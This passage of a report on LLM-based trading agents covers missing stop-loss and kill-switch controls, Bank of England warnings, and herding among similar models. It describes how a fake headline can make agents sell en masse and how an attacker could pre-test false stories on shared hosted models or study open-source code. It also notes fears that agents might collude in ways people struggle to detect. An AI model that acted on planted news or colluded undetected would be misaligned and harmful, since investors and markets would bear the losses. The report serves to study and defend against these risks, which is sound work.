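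None of the designs could halt trading without waiting for the language model. TradingAgents, the most widely used of these designs, took more than four minutes per decision even in its fastest configuration.

The ratings are based on papers, so a control that a paper doesn't mention may still exist in the running system. Some ratings are also debatable, and a language model that repeated the assessment disagreed with the human reviewers on 53 per cent of the ratings. The finding about news is more reliable than most because it depends on whether a paper describes two specific checks.

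Seven of the 15 designs have published code, which the reviewers examined separately. None of the seven releases can send an order to a broker, and none enforces a stop-loss or position limit outside the language model. Four lack a component that their paper or documentation describes, such as QuantAgent's risk agent. To trade automatically with this code, users have to write the connection to a broker themselves, and nothing requires them to add limits when they do.

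### Why professional firms may differ

A firm with a profitable agent has good reason not to publish its design, and its most important controls may sit outside the agent, in the software that sends its orders. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the rules that apply. EU law requires investment firms to test trading algorithms before using them, apply controls before each trade, monitor trading in real time and keep records. The EU's markets regulator also holds firms fully responsible for algorithms they buy from others.

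A private investor who connects an open-source agent to a brokerage account is not an investment firm and has no such duties, although the broker may run its own checks.

In April 2026, US banking regulators replaced their guidance on managing model risk, and the new version does not cover generative or agentic AI. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* cites a survey by Wolters Kluwer, an information company, in which 72 per cent of US banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting failures. That figure covers banks' AI models in general, and trading desks may have stricter controls.

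### Private investors who let agents trade

According to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, the US retail broker Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026. The paper also lists Composer and RockAlpha as services whose agents manage real money.

*Fake News, Real Crashes* estimates that an attacker would need about a thousand similar agents to make $10,000. That is less than 1 per cent of Robinhood's agentic accounts, though the agents would all have to react alike. The number of accounts does not show how much money the agents control, how many are active, or how many need their owner's approval for each trade.

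Human approval of AI agents' actions may become rarer. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June 2026 that relying on a human to check every action by an agent was "unlikely to be realistic", according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*.

### What regulators expect to go wrong

The Bank of England has discussed these risks publicly for several years. *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), a speech by an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, considered how firms' use of AI models could threaten financial stability. Hall was concerned about "deep trading agents", which their owners only partly understand. Kitco (2024) reported that such agents might collude in ways that people would struggle to detect, or learn to make markets less stable. Hall wanted firms to test their agents extensively against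 each other before using them.

In October 2025, Hall told members of parliament that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk yet from AI in financial markets but would watch for herding, where many traders do the same thing at once (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By April 2026, the Bank was working with other countries' authorities on how AI agents might affect trading. *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reported that the Bank's tests of AI risks would focus on herding. The Bank of England (2026) also lists the operational risks of relying on AI service providers as one of four areas it monitors.

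Breeden's June speech, *Agents of change* (2026), called on central banks to adapt fast. According to Constantin (2026), in *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, agents could make markets more volatile if they reacted in unison, and might need new regulation. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported that the Financial Policy Committee's November assessment examined what could happen when many agents respond to similar information. The same month, Hall warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity, according to Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*.

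These are warnings about possible harms, not empirical findings, and they mostly concern agents that cause trouble without being attacked. But if many agents respond to news in the same way, an attacker could influence them all with one false story.

### How similarly different agents react

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* tested how small language models from three companies (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash) respond to fake news. All three sold their whole position after a single fake headline. They did the same after reading the fake press release that in 2000 cut the value of the technology company Emulex by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes.

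The researchers then built a simulated market in which hundreds of agents made decisions the way these models had. With 400 agents, the fake headline caused a crash in every run. The trading pause that US exchanges apply when a large stock's price moves too far never started in 300 runs with the headline. An automatic order freeze that did not wait for the language model prevented the crashes, as did hard loss limits.

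The effect depends on how much of the simulated market the 400 agents held, so their number means little by itself. Each agent also sold everything in one order, and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle. Real agents that check the news at different times would spread their selling out, giving other traders time to buy or to discover that the story was false.

Another study that the paper cites found that ten language-model forecasters in a prediction market were worth only about 1.4 independent ones. If every pair of forecasters has the same correlation $\rho$, the usual formula gives

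$$\frac{10}{1 + 9\rho} = 1.4,$$

so $\rho$ is about 0.68. With a correlation that high, averaging several models' forecasts removes little of their error. The study was about forecasting, so the figure does not show how often a false story would fool several models at once.

### Shared models, suppliers and code

Of the 15 academic designs, 12 used a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family and ten used GPT-4 itself. Two designs picked at random would have a 43 per cent chance of both using GPT-4 itself. These counts come from the papers and are already out of date. Four of the seven code releases now include settings for newer models from several companies, and TradingAgents uses GPT-6 Sol by default.

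Thirteen of the designs use commercial models hosted by their providers. The weights are secret, but anyone can pay to use the same model, so an attacker can test false stories on it before posting them. That is much better access than an outsider has to a firm's private price predictor, although the attacker would still have to guess the agent's prompt and the contents of its memory.

Ren and colleagues point out that providers also update these models, so the version a firm tested may not be the one it is running. An update could stop an attack from working, or enable one that had failed before, for every agent that uses the model.

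News suppliers are another shared component. The practitioners' answers suggest that many firms depend on providers such as Bloomberg and Refinitiv, so a false story in one provider's feed could reach many systems. Rizvani and colleagues think tampering inside a provider is unlikely. An attacker might not need to tamper with a feed if a reputable outlet repeats a false claim by mistake, as CNBC and Reuters did with the tariff rumour in April 2025.

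An attacker can learn from open-source code how an agent works, including which sources it reads and how its parts pass on information. By October 2026, more than 100,000 GitHub users had starred TradingAgents, an open-source trading framework. A star is only a bookmark, so the number of people trading with it could be far smaller. Users can also change the prompts and the model, so the version they run may differ from the public code.

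None of these figures shows how similar professional firms' price predictors are. Rizvani and colleagues treat a system's parameters, training data, full portfolio and price feeds as confidential. Their attacker knows only that the system trades on headlines and that it trades at least one particular stock. *When AI Meets Wall Street* also names proprietary data and deployment settings as obstacles to reproducing research.

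This secrecy matters because the transfer tests on price predictors gave the surrogate the same features and training data as the victim. A regulator could check how realistic that is without exposing any firm, by collecting feature lists in confidence and publishing only how much they overlap.
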